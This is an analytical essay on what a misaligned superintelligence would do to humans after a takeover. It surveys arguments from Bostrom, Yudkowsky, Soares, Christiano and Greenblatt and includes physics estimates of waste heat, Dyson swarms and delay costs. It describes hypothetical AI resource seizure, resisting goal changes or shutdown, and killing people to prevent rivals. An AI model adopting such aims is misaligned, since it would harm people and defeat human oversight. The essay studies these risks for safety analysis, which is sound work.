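# Would an unfriendly superintelligence kill people or make them suffer? Why the answer depends on how human its motives are

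## What the question asks and the terms it needs

In one of two common pictures of a hostile artificial intelligence (AI), the machine hates people. The best-known example is AM, the military supercomputer in Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), which kills almost all of humanity and keeps five survivors alive for more than a century to torment them. AM explains its motive in a speech quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*. It says that it contains 387.44 million miles of printed circuits, and that the word "hate" written on every tiny stretch of them would not equal a billionth of the hate it feels.

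In the other picture, the machine has nothing against anyone. The standard version comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It resists attempts to change that goal, and it turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. Nobody expects a laboratory to build this "paperclip maximiser". *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that paperclips suit the thought experiment because the goal is unlikely and stirs little feeling, whereas curing cancer or winning a war would stir a good deal.

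A paperclip maximiser able to take over the Earth would understand very well that people live there and object, so it is misleading to describe it, as people sometimes do, as a machine that does not notice its victims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone, make this point in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reject the story in which overworked AIs turn vengeful, because it assumes human emotions without argument. They also reject the story in which an AI carries out its task and never learns that people wanted something else, because a good predictor would know what its operators meant. They expect an AI that knows what people want, gives it no weight, and kills people as a side effect of its projects or as a step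 towards completing them.

The choice between the two pictures matters because AM's victims live and suffer, while the paperclip maximiser's die, probably fast. To work out what a hostile AI would do to people, we therefore have to ask what motives it would have, and in particular how closely they would resemble human ones.

### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Bostrom's definition includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. It excludes Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, because Deep Blue could only play chess. It also excludes corporations and the scientific community, which achieve more than any single person but are not one integrated intellect.

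An unfriendly AI, more often called a misaligned AI, has goals that conflict with what its makers and people in general want, but it need not be hostile. An optimiser is a system that searches for the actions that best achieve its goal. Having a "goal" in this sense does not imply having feelings. For example, the chess computer Deep Blue behaved as though it wanted to win, but it had no passion for chess.

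An agent wants its terminal goals for their own sake and its instrumental goals only as a means to something else. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another page of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with car doors. People constantly open them to get somewhere, but it would be odd to want a drug that made opening them delightful. Similarly, an AI might injure people because doing so helps it achieve something else or because it wants them injured as an end in itself, and an observer might not be able to tell which from a single act.

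Takeover means that misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over the world. The question is whether people would die or suffer if that happened. The likelihood of takeover is a separate question, and someone could think takeover very improbable and still have a firm view about what would follow.

### Goals, intelligence and what most goals require

Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go together with more or less any final goal. He called this the orthogonality thesis. It implies that a superintelligence could have a goal as silly as making paperclips, though one might expect a mind that clever to see that the goal is pointless. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. This skill can serve a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi as well as it serves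 a philanthropist. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis could be true even if moral truths exist and anyone who fully grasps them must act on them, because a machine could be superb at planning yet lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but notes that the man could still be an excellent planner.

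The orthogonality thesis doesn't establish how probable any given goal is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers exaggerate the danger when they move from the claim that a system can be intelligent without being benevolent to the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no connection between the two traits. This criticism is fair but limited. Bostrom says in a note to his paper that the thesis concerns logical possibility, though he adds elsewhere that a superintelligence that calculates pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That is an engineering judgement from 2012, and it needs separate evidence about how developers actually build AI systems.

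The orthogonality thesis alone does not imply that a superintelligence would kill anyone. The psychologist Steven Pinker, a well-known sceptic of AI risk, relied on the same idea in 2015. He wrote that being smart is not the same as wanting something, and concluded that fears of machines taking over project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, quotes Pinker and replies that the researchers he has in mind do not fear an evil or domineering machine. A machine without emotions can still kill people, as a heat-seeking missile does.

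Pinker and Bostrom disagree about a further claim, instrumental convergence. It holds that some instrumental goals are useful for almost any terminal goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, the machine that wants digits of pi would get more digits with more computers, and none after someone switched it off or gave it a different goal. It therefore has reason to acquire resources and to protect both itself and its goal, although it has no lust for power or fear of death. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that people might be threats to such a machine and certainly are physical resources.

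A modest goal may not remove the problem. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep gathering resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so didn't sacrifice anything else it cared about. Bostrom qualifies the argument, though later writers do not always repeat his qualifications. It works best for what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. He writes that among several powerful AIs, strategic considerations complicate matters in ways nobody yet fully understands. Even if we know that an agent will want resources, we can't tell from that alone what it will do to get them.

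### Four outcomes

Death and suffering are two of at least four possible outcomes of an unfriendly superintelligence, and one of them can accompany any of the others.

| Outcome | What happens | Is it an s-risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Every human dies | Not by itself |
| Survival without power | People live, perhaps in comfort, and no longer decide anything important | No |
| Survival in misery | People live, in conditions many would judge worse than death | Only if the total suffering is vast |
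| Suffering of other minds | Animals, digital minds or simulated beings suffer, whether or not humans survive | Yes, if the total suffering is vast |

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond all the suffering on Earth so far. The last column uses this definition. AM's extreme treatment of its five captives would not qualify. One lifetime of misery for everyone now alive probably wouldn't qualify either, because the comparison includes the suffering of every earlier human generation and every animal that ever lived. The paper lists a "global hellscape" among the worst suffering risks, but by its definition a hellscape qualifies only if the misery goes on for a very long time, reaches far larger populations or is much more intense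 than anything before it.

An older definition, from the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), gives somewhat different results because it compares the suffering with how much we should expect the future to contain anyway. Both definitions depend on the scale of the suffering, which is why minds other than those of living humans matter so much to the subject. Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that a single star could support 10^25 minds. That many minds could only be digital, and DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether digital minds can suffer at all.

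Extinction and an s-risk can therefore occur together. In *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish give the example of a misaligned AI that wipes out humanity and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations. They also give an example of an outcome that is neither, in which an AI keeps humans as "pets" and limits their potential but doesn't cause them immense suffering. Most people would call that a catastrophe too, but this report has to keep it separate from death and misery because different motives would produce it.

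### A formula as an aid

A small piece of notation helps to keep the motives apart. It is only an aid, and no real AI need contain anything like it. Suppose the AI chooses its actions so as to maximise

G + w·H

where G measures how far it achieves its own goal (paperclips, say), H measures how well people's lives go by their own lights, and w is the weight it gives to H. Let H be zero when nobody is alive, positive when people's lives go well on the whole, and negative when they would be better off dead. Sotala and Gloor use a similar scale for single lives, with +1 for a mostly happy life, 0 for never existing and −1 for a mostly unhappy one. The idea that H can fall below zero has some support outside philosophy. They cite a survey in which most of the seriously ill hospital patients questioned rated some conditions, such as being unable to get out of bed, as worse than death. Those were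 judgements about conditions the patients imagined, which may not match what people who live with them would say.

If w = 0, the AI is indifferent. H drops out, and whatever happens to people is a by-product of pursuing G. Indifference gives the AI no reason to kill anyone. Any such reason must come from G, through the need for resources and safety that most goals create, according to the instrumental convergence thesis.

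If w is positive but very small, the AI cares slightly. Suppose it compares a plan that spares people with a plan that kills them. It spares them when

w × (gain in H from sparing them) > (loss in G from sparing them).

So a tiny w may be enough if the AI gives up little by sparing people, but even a larger w may not be enough if it gives up a lot. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, doubts that we would get even the tiny w. He thinks that making an AI care about people a little, and keep caring as it grows more capable and reflects on its goals, is almost as hard as solving alignment as a whole.

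A negative w is cruelty, in the sense of a terminal preference that people's lives go badly. (Psychologists distinguish several kinds of cruel motive, all of which w represents here.) An AI with a negative w prefers misery to death, because death brings H only to zero and misery brings it lower. It therefore has a reason to keep its victims alive, as AM does. But if w is only slightly below zero and keeping people alive takes too many resources, the AI will kill them, because it still prefers an H of zero to people living well. Extinction would therefore not prove that the AI had been indifferent.

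The formula misses an important case, an AI whose goal involves people but not their welfare. Such an AI might want as many living humans as possible and have no interest in what their lives are like. Its w is zero, like the paperclip maximiser's, but people are now part of G, and it cannot get what it wants by killing them all. Bostrom raised a subtler version in 2003, in which a well-meaning team could give a superintelligence a goal that looks desirable but leads to a "false utopia", where things essential to human flourishing are permanently lost. Researchers call such a goal a near miss when it resembles human values but is wrong in a way that leaves people alive and badly off. H also counts only people, so the formula leaves out the suffering of any other mind.

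### The thesis to test

The reasoning behind the paperclip picture is that an indifferent superintelligence would kill people, and that only a mind whose goals concern people would be cruel to them.

The claim about indifference is a prediction, and it would be false if the AI gained nothing by killing people. It also wouldn't apply to an AI that cared slightly about people and could spare them with little loss to its other goals. The claim about cruelty is closer to a matter of definition, since an agent can't want people to suffer for its own satisfaction unless its goals involve people. Whether a machine would develop such goals is an open question. DiGiovanni thinks it possible, for instance if AIs faced selection pressures like those that made humans vengeful.

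Both claims are compatible with an indifferent AI causing suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that an optimiser with no concern for suffering would create suffering minds if doing so helped its objective even slightly. Such an AI would have w = 0 and no malice, but it could still bring about an s-risk after the last human had died.

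## How an AI indifferent to people would kill them

An AI with w = 0 acts only to increase G, so people matter to it only as resources or obstacles. Writers most often sum this up with a sentence from Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008, in draft by August 2006), which says that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something ..." People usually quote this without mentioning that it describes an AI with molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build things molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky thought that nobody could stop such an AI from rearranging all the matter in the solar system, and that this would kill us unless the AI chose the new arrangement partly for its effect on living things.

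In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares gives three reasons to expect that an AI indifferent to people would kill them. It would take the sun's energy, use living matter as fuel, and want to stop people from building a rival. He calls the outcome overdetermined, meaning that the AI would still kill people even if one of these reasons turned out to be wrong. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that a fourth route, industry that wrecks the climate, is more important and easier to believe than the point about the sun, and would probably come sooner.

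### Industry and heat

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat, whatever the machines are for. A planet loses heat by radiating it into space, at a rate that rises with the fourth power of its temperature. We can therefore estimate how much heavy industry would warm Earth without knowing what the AI wants to make.

Figures in Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, imply that Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight and that humanity uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. The ratio is roughly 6,000, so energy use would match the sun's input after 12 to 13 doublings. If that energy came from nuclear fusion or another source that adds new heat, Earth would have to radiate twice as much as it does now. Its radiating temperature, currently about 255 K (−18 °C), would become

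2^(1/4) × 255 K ≈ 303 K.

That is the temperature of the planet as seen from space. The ground is warmer, about 288 K on average, because the atmosphere traps heat. Scaling that average by the same factor gives about 342 K, or nearly 70 °C.

People would be in danger well before that. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) collects several thresholds from earlier research and gives a formula for the warming that waste heat causes. The table applies this formula to present energy use.

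| Doublings of today's energy use | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Surface warming | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | about 0.01 K | Negligible beside greenhouse gases |
| 9 | about 20 | about 6 K | Possible worldwide collapse of biodiversity |
| 10 | about 42 | about 12 K | Large areas too hot for humans and most other mammals |
| 12 | about 170 | about 42 K | Oceans start to lose their water to space |
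| 12 to 13 | about 240 | about 54 K | Waste heat equals absorbed sunlight |

These figures ignore any further warming from changes in the atmosphere, so they are probably too low. An independent calculation agrees with the third row. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, found that 12 K of warming corresponds to about 2.2 × 10^16 watts, and that growth of 2% a year would cause that much warming by 2370.

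An AI's industry might grow much faster than that. If it doubled every year, it would pass the same point in a decade. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that growth of 15% a year, the recent rate for AI's electricity demand, would bring Earth to the boiling point of water in about 67 years. This is a weak forecast, because it applies the growth rate of a sector that used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 to all energy use. But the details matter little once growth is exponential. Their formula leaves out the atmosphere's greenhouse effect, for example, and including it moves the date by only about five years.

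Warming of 12 K would raise the average surface temperature to about 27 °C, which would kill a great many people but barely affect a factory. Human governments would have every reason to stop before then, but an indifferent AI would have no reason to stop until the heat began to interfere with its equipment. Heat is the easiest by-product to calculate, but there would be others. A machine that doesn't breathe or drink has no reason of its own to keep the air and rivers clean.

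If the AI ran everything on sunlight collected at the ground, its solar panels would add only the heat from light that Earth would otherwise have reflected, because the rest would have turned into heat anyway. But covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would leave nowhere to grow food, and Balbi and Lingam's formula implies that it would still warm Earth by about 27 K.

An early move into space could keep waste heat from killing people. Industry on the Moon or Mercury doesn't heat Earth, and space offers far more energy. Earth might never get hot if a small cargo of machines that copy themselves is enough to start an economy out there, but it probably would if the AI needs decades' worth of heavy industry here first. Nobody knows which is true, so I would treat death by waste heat as likely, but not certain, if industry grows fast on Earth.

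### The sun's output

Once the AI moves into space, Soares's argument about the sun becomes relevant. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output. An AI that wanted the rest could build a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the sun. The physicist Freeman Dyson proposed the idea in 1960. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, matching the sun's whole output would take about 44 doublings of present energy use, compared with 12 or 13 to match the sunlight Earth absorbs.

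Soares says that Earth would freeze when the AI wrapped the sun in collectors or took it apart. Taking the sun apart would freeze Earth, but collectors might not, because they must eventually give off the energy they use as infrared radiation. If they orbit closer to the sun than Earth does and radiate evenly in all directions, Earth could go on receiving roughly as much heat as before, but almost no visible light. Plants can't photosynthesise with infrared, so people would starve instead of freezing. Earth would freeze if the AI stored the energy or beamed it elsewhere, but people would die in either case.

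The AI could avoid all this by leaving a gap that lets sunlight reach Earth. The gap would reduce its energy supply by less than a billionth, but with w = 0 it gains nothing by giving up even that much.

### Living matter as fuel

Soares's argument about fuel is the closest to the sentence about atoms and the easiest to check against published numbers. He says that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting the sunlight that falls on it in a day. He says he is quoting the figure from memory and hasn't done the calculation for years.

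*Human domination of the biosphere* (Schramski, Gattie and Brown, 2015) estimates that living matter on Earth contains about 550 billion tonnes of carbon and stores about 1.9 × 10^22 joules. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018), a census of all the kingdoms of life, gives the same carbon total, with about 470 billion tonnes on land. The stored energy equals the sunlight the whole planet absorbs in a little under two days. For land alone, the equivalent is about five days. Soares's figure is too high by a factor of two on land and five overall, although a square metre of dense forest may well reach it.

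The mistake hardly weakens his argument, which needs only that burning living matter yields more energy than gathering it takes. Forests, at least, meet that condition, since people have gained energy by gathering and burning wood for as long as they have had fire. The AI also doesn't have to choose between the biosphere and the sun. Soares adds that it has a reason to hurry, because the expansion of the universe is steadily carrying galaxies out of reach. If it gets going slightly earlier, it can reach a few more of them.

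Still, living matter is a minor source of energy and carbon. It holds about as much energy as humanity now uses in 30 years, which might matter to an AI in its first months. An AI with working fusion reactors could get about 800 million times as much from the deuterium (heavy hydrogen) in the oceans, by Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate. Human bodies contain about 60 million tonnes of carbon, according to Bar-On and colleagues, or about one part in 9,000 of the carbon in all living matter. Burning them would release as much energy as Earth absorbs from the sun in 17 seconds. Carbon is also plentiful elsewhere, as the world's coal resources weigh about 21 trillion tonnes.

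A superintelligence would have much more use for the land, water and sunlight that people depend on than for the people themselves. So the sentence about atoms, though true, is a poor guide to what would kill us.

### Removing a possible source of rivals

The routes so far would kill people as a side effect, since the AI's plans would work just as well if Earth were uninhabited. Soares's remaining reason concerns people directly: having built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might compete with the first for everything it wants. Even if people alone were no threat to a superintelligence, a rival of similar ability could be.

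The AI could deal with this by watching everyone closely and stopping any attempt. Soares thinks killing people would be much easier than building a surveillance system that works against clever opponents. Carl Shulman, another researcher who commented on the post, disagrees about the difficulty. He points out that an AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to each human, and that the resources this takes would not be large compared with those needed to feed that human.

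I think both could be right at different times. Shortly after a takeover, the AI might have few robots and incomplete control, and a hidden laboratory with enough computer chips could be a serious danger to it. Decades later, the same laboratory would be trivial to find. The motive is therefore strongest at the beginning, when the AI may also still need people to run power stations and factories. It could also remove most of the danger by destroying chip factories and data centres, which would leave people alive but unable to build anything dangerous. However, an AI with w = 0 would choose this only if it were at least as reliable as killing them and took no more resources, because the AI would gain nothing from spending even a little on guarding people.

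The fear of rivals makes "overdetermined" a fair description because it depends only on the AI having something to lose. The reasons involving heat, sunlight and fuel all depend on the AI wanting a great deal of matter or energy, so none of them would apply if it didn't.

### Cows and horses

Humans are far more powerful than cows but haven't exterminated them, because cows are useful. Perhaps being useful to an AI would protect people too. Soares replies that we keep cows because we can't yet turn their ingredients into something we like better. If laboratory-grown meat becomes good enough, he expects the number of cows to fall sharply, as the number of horses did after the invention of the car.

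He applies the same reasoning to trade. People might offer a superintelligence their labour or ideas, but it would accept only until it could use the same resources to make a better trading partner, or a machine that worked without pay. In *Its Favorite Things*, a page of their book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares claim more generally that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. That seems right for a mature superintelligence that cares only about G, though a younger one might find people useful for some time.

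Horses didn't die out, though, which makes the example more favourable to people than it first appears. Soares accepts that horses survived and says this is because some people like them. In the formula, that liking is a positive w, and an AI with w = 0 would keep no horses once it had cars.

### Why it would have no reason to torture anyone

Suppose the AI compares two plans, one that kills people when they get in the way and one that keeps them alive in misery. With w = 0, it chooses between them only by their effect on G.

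Keeping people alive uses resources. Schramski and colleagues put a person's metabolism at about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 8 × 10^11 watts of food, or about 4% of the energy humanity uses today. They also need farmland, water and shelter, as well as guards if they are prisoners. None of this adds to G, so the AI prefers the first plan, and would still prefer it if keeping people alive took a thousandth of the resources. This would change if living people were useful for some other purpose, because keeping them alive could then add to G.

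An indifferent AI would have no reason to be merciful either. It would use whichever method was quickest or took the fewest resources, or it would kill people only as a side effect of its other activities. People might die quickly if a war over control ended in a sudden attack. If the AI let its industry heat the planet or block sunlight, many would die slowly from heat or hunger, and it would do nothing to hasten or delay their deaths.

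### Whether it would stop or go elsewhere

Another hope is that the AI would lose interest in us. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber expects very intelligent AIs to be interested mainly in one another. He notes that humans are much cleverer than ants but exterminate only the few that invade our homes. A reader quotes his remarks in a comment under a 2016 post by the economist Bryan Caplan.

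An AI's indifference to people would do little to protect them from losing their home to it. Ants do well around people because they need little and can live on land that we also use. Humans need farmland, fresh water and a fairly narrow range of temperatures, so chimpanzees are a closer comparison. Yudkowsky and Soares use it in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, another page of the supplement. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, although hardly anyone wants to harm them and many people work to protect them. People want the land and timber where chimpanzees live. Humanity already had plenty of territory elsewhere, but it could keep that and take the forest as well. An AI could similarly take both Earth and the asteroids.

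The chimpanzee analogy supports the claim that ordinary demand for resources can ruin a species without malice. It doesn't show that the species would die out, since chimpanzees still exist, partly because some people care about them. The argument for human extinction also has to assume that the AI would care less about us than people care about chimpanzees, or that it would take far more than people have.

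Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would stop gathering resources once it had enough, in the way that people want oxygen but don't spend their lives stockpiling it. They argue that an AI would probably have many goals, and that a single one without a limit is enough to keep it gathering more. Even a simple goal can have this effect, as with the AI that kept recounting its 32 paperclips. They also give the example of an AI that wants only to paint a particular car red, which could keep building defences in case anyone ever tried to paint it blue. And an AI that would be satisfied with a few solar systems would still start building on Earth, where people live.

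I find the reply persuasive for an AI with w = 0, but it depends heavily on w being exactly zero. A slight desire to be more certain about a car's paint can outweigh the survival of humanity only if the AI gives that survival no weight. The reply also depends on the AI pursuing its goals with no limit on time or effort. A system built to finish a task and then stop would be an exception, if developers could make one that did so reliably.

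Soares's argument applies only to an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity and to sentient life in general. He added a note saying so at the start of his post after Christiano and Shulman objected. He told them that the argument alone can't establish that we would probably all die, and that the case also needs the claim that AI is unlikely to care about us at all. He and Yudkowsky believe that claim, but the routes to death described above provide no evidence for it.

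Caplan rejects the wider case for alarm, but in his 2016 post he agreed with Yudkowsky that a paperclip maximiser could hurt people without hating them. They disagreed about how quickly AI would become powerful and how much we should worry that it isn't "automatically nice". Soares thinks an AI is moderately likely to care a little about something resembling humans, but he suspects it would then replace us with a version it liked better.

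## How little caring it would take to leave people alive

An AI that gives people no weight would kill them for a gain as small as an hour saved. If it gives them even a little weight, its choice depends on how much it would lose by sparing them, and the usual estimates of that loss are tiny. In a comment under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would increase the resources an AI could use by between a trillionth and a billionth. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt puts the loss from keeping people alive at probably well under a billionth.

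Christiano and Greenblatt both think that sparing people would mainly slow an AI down. It would have to build up its industry more slowly, or start it somewhere less convenient than Earth. Christiano thinks the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and Greenblatt expects less than a month. On the much faster timetable that Christiano attributes to Soares and Yudkowsky's institute, the delay would be hours or days.

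### The price of a month

Because the universe is expanding, the longer a superintelligence waits to leave Earth, the less of the universe it can ever reach. *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) calculates that anything leaving today, even at the speed of light, could only reach places that are now within 16.5 billion light years. That region contains about 20 billion galaxies.

Each year of waiting takes one light year off that radius. The volume of a sphere depends on the cube of its radius, so the fraction of the volume lost is three times as large as the fraction of the radius:

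3 × 1/16,500,000,000 ≈ 1/5,500,000,000.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, or about three galaxies a year. Waiting a month would lose a twelfth as much, roughly one part in 66 billion, which falls inside Christiano's range. The speed of the AI's spacecraft hardly changes the result. Spacecraft travelling at half the speed of light could reach only half as far, but each year of waiting would also reduce their range by only half a light year.

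A superintelligence would give up only one star by leaving people the whole solar system forever, but would lose billions of stars, about a quarter of a galaxy, by delaying its expansion into space by a month.

These figures assume that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which most cosmologists expect but Ord does not regard as settled. They also assume that nobody else wants the galaxies. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, considers aliens who are expanding towards us and would take whatever the AI was late to claim. He thinks the nearest are probably at least 100 million light years away, since otherwise they would have arrived already, and estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million. If such aliens surrounded us at exactly that distance, the calculation above would give a loss of about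 one part in 33 million for a year's delay and one in 400 million for a month's. Both losses are still very small, but they are larger than a billionth.

In the formula, let G equal 1 when the AI gets everything within reach, and let its concern for people be w times the gain in H from sparing them. The AI will accept a delay if the fraction of the universe it loses is smaller than that concern.

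| Concern for people, relative to everything within reach | Longest delay the AI would accept |
|---|---|
| One trillionth | About 2 days |
| One billionth | About 5½ years |
| One millionth | About 5,500 years |

So a trillionth wouldn't be enough for a month's delay, but a billionth would be more than enough. The table assumes that the AI wants the last galaxy as much as the first and doesn't mind getting it later.

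### Earth, shelters or uploads

An AI could keep people alive with fewer resources than it would take to leave Earth as it is. Greenblatt points out in the Redwood Research notes that an AI might boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while keeping people in shelters. It might also scan their brains and run them as software (uploading). He guesses that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, and that shelters would take less than that. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth or even less.

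Whether an uploaded person has survived is partly a matter of definition. Greenblatt counts uploading as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. Soares says most people he meets would call it death if an AI destroyed their bodies and later ran a stored copy of their brains. Christiano replied to him that the distinction matters if an AI cares about people at the level of a trillionth, but that he doesn't think people would have to lose their bodies if it cares at the level of a billionth. The table supports Christiano, since two days is probably too short to protect Earth but may be long enough to copy people's brains.

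### Would an AI care even that much?

Christiano argues that an unfriendly superintelligence might spend a trillionth of its resources on leaving people alive, because that is such a small share. For humanity, a trillionth comes to about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on the environment and on respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He thinks most societies would also pay that much to avoid killing strangers they mostly don't care about.

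In an exchange with Soares, Christiano narrowed the caring in question to kindness, by which he meant wanting weak creatures that happen to exist to get what they want. Humans show some kindness even towards cows. We kill them when it helps us, but not for arbitrarily small gains. Christiano estimates that humanity would give well over a millionth of its resources to such weak creatures. Humans are the only highly intelligent minds we have observed, so he finds it odd to be confident that AIs will have a million times less kindness than we do.

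He also explains why small amounts of kindness might be common. Human preferences are a mess of separate wants that differ between people and within each person. If a mind has more such wants, and they depend less on one another, it is more likely that at least a trillionth of them favour the weak. Natural selection would hardly reduce so small a share, because it does its owner almost no harm. Training might not remove it from an AI either.

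One objection is that we are treating kindness, a human peculiarity, as normal. Christiano agrees that this would be a fair reply to someone who expected AIs to like art because we do. But any species about to build a powerful AI, kind or not, would want to know whether the AI would be kind to it, so unusually kind species are no more likely to ask the question.

Yudkowsky's objection is different. As Christiano summarises it, human kindness came from a series of accidents, none of which machine learning would repeat. For example, our ancestors had to trade favours, and they understood other people by imagining themselves in their place. Christiano thinks a long list of causes supports the opposite conclusion. If many unrelated things made humans kinder, other kinds of mind probably have some causes of kindness too. AI systems, for instance, learn to imitate people, many of whom are kind,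 and developers reward them for seeming kind.

He concedes that evolution shaped our motives while our ancestors were still not very clever, whereas developers keep training AIs as they become more capable. If kindness were a real handicap in that training, enough training would eventually remove it. But he doubts that ordinary training makes kindness a handicap.

A single example is weak evidence of how common kindness is among possible minds. It is better evidence against near-certainty that an AI would have none, and Christiano mostly uses it that way. He told Soares that he could see the chance of an AI caring a little falling to 50%, but not to 10%. By the same reasoning, when the stakes for the AI are this small, an equally slight dislike of people would be enough to make it kill them.

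### Seventy-seven dollars

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) is Yudkowsky's best-known reply to the argument that an AI would leave people alive because it would lose so little by doing so. An AI that left Earth its sunlight would give up about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's output. The same share of the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, is $77. Yudkowsky argues that an AI won't give up the sunlight just because the loss is small, any more than Arnault will send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it.

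This argument refutes the view it was written against, that the solar system is so large that even an AI with no concern for us would leave Earth alone. It doesn't refute Christiano, who thinks the AI might want to leave Earth alone even if that meant giving up some resources. Yudkowsky himself says that Arnault could easily spend $77 on an expensive cookie "if he wanted to", and that whether he did would depend almost entirely on his wanting to.

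His next point is harder for Christiano to answer. If Arnault gave his money away at random, $77 at a time, he would run out after about 2.2 billion gifts, and there are far more possible uses for $77 than that. Similarly, an AI with billions of small preferences scattered over everything imaginable might have none about us. Christiano answers that we wouldn't be a random target, because an AI deals with its creators throughout its development, which makes them an obvious thing for it to have preferences about. That makes some preference about people fairly likely, but people might not like the result.

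### A better substitute

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares suspects that an AI would replace us with a version it liked better. For example, if it liked human conversation, it could probably build something whose conversation it preferred and that took up less room.

He used a similar argument to question whether humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend $5 to give all the fish in the world what they want, but not if the same $5 could help them grow into creatures that understood friendship, which he would prefer. An AI might likewise spend all of a small budget for human welfare on something similar that it preferred. Or it might grant people's wishes, but only the most careful people would manage to use theirs without coming to harm, and a baby's wishes would be an even worse guide to what is good for it.

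Oliver Habryka, in the same discussion, suspects that kindness towards existing creatures would not survive a superintelligence's reflection. People who stop believing in sky gods stop making sacrifices to them, and they don't see this as becoming cruel, because the concept no longer makes sense to them. An AI might likewise drop the concept of "what humans want", or might extend its kindness to an idealised human instead. He suggests, very speculatively, that for a language model this ideal might be a mind much better suited than ours to producing internet text.

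Christiano thinks caring is less delicate than this suggests. If you want to help some creatures and find that they hate your plan, you try a different one. You don't need a theory of their true interests to see that they don't want to be killed.

The objection about substitutes is strong if the AI likes some feature of people, because it could make things that have more of that feature. The objection is much weaker if the AI cares about the particular people who exist, as a parent cares about a child, because no substitute would be those people. Christiano and Soares disagree mainly about which kind of caring to expect, and neither has direct evidence about superintelligences. The exchange did move Soares somewhat towards thinking that an unfriendly AI would keep existing people and alter them to suit its preferences instead of killing them, though that would count as survival only in a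 loose sense.

### When slight caring would fail

An AI that cared slightly about people might still kill them. The most likely time is probably during the takeover, when it could still lose. If killing most of humanity raised its chance of winning by one in a million, the AI would benefit as much as it would from avoiding 5,500 years of delay. Greenblatt therefore expects a tiny amount of caring to reduce deaths very little at that stage. Christiano estimates that once the AI is secure, it could guard against humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

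Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research describe three ways a superintelligence that cares slightly about people could still fail to leave them alive when the danger comes from industrial growth.

The AI might be impatient. If it valued everything 10% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would make it lose nearly 1% of what it wanted, about 600 million times the loss calculated from galaxies. Greenblatt adds that very impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because much of what they wanted would have lost its value by the time they got it, and a deal with humans might look better.

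Several AIs might also be racing one another. Suppose two AIs of equal size double their industry every month, and each one's share of industry at the end of the race becomes its share of the universe. If one pauses for a month to protect people, its share falls from a half to a third. It loses a sixth of the universe, whereas a single AI in control would have lost one part in 66 billion. Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An agreement to slow down together would reduce the loss to almost nothing, but only if the AIs could make one and trust each other to keep it.

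A long race between AIs could also eliminate the ones that care about people, if every AI that uses resources to help people loses ground to those that don't. A caring AI that plans ahead could avoid this by acting as ruthlessly as its rivals until the race was over. It could then start helping people, but that would be too late for anyone who had died in the meantime.

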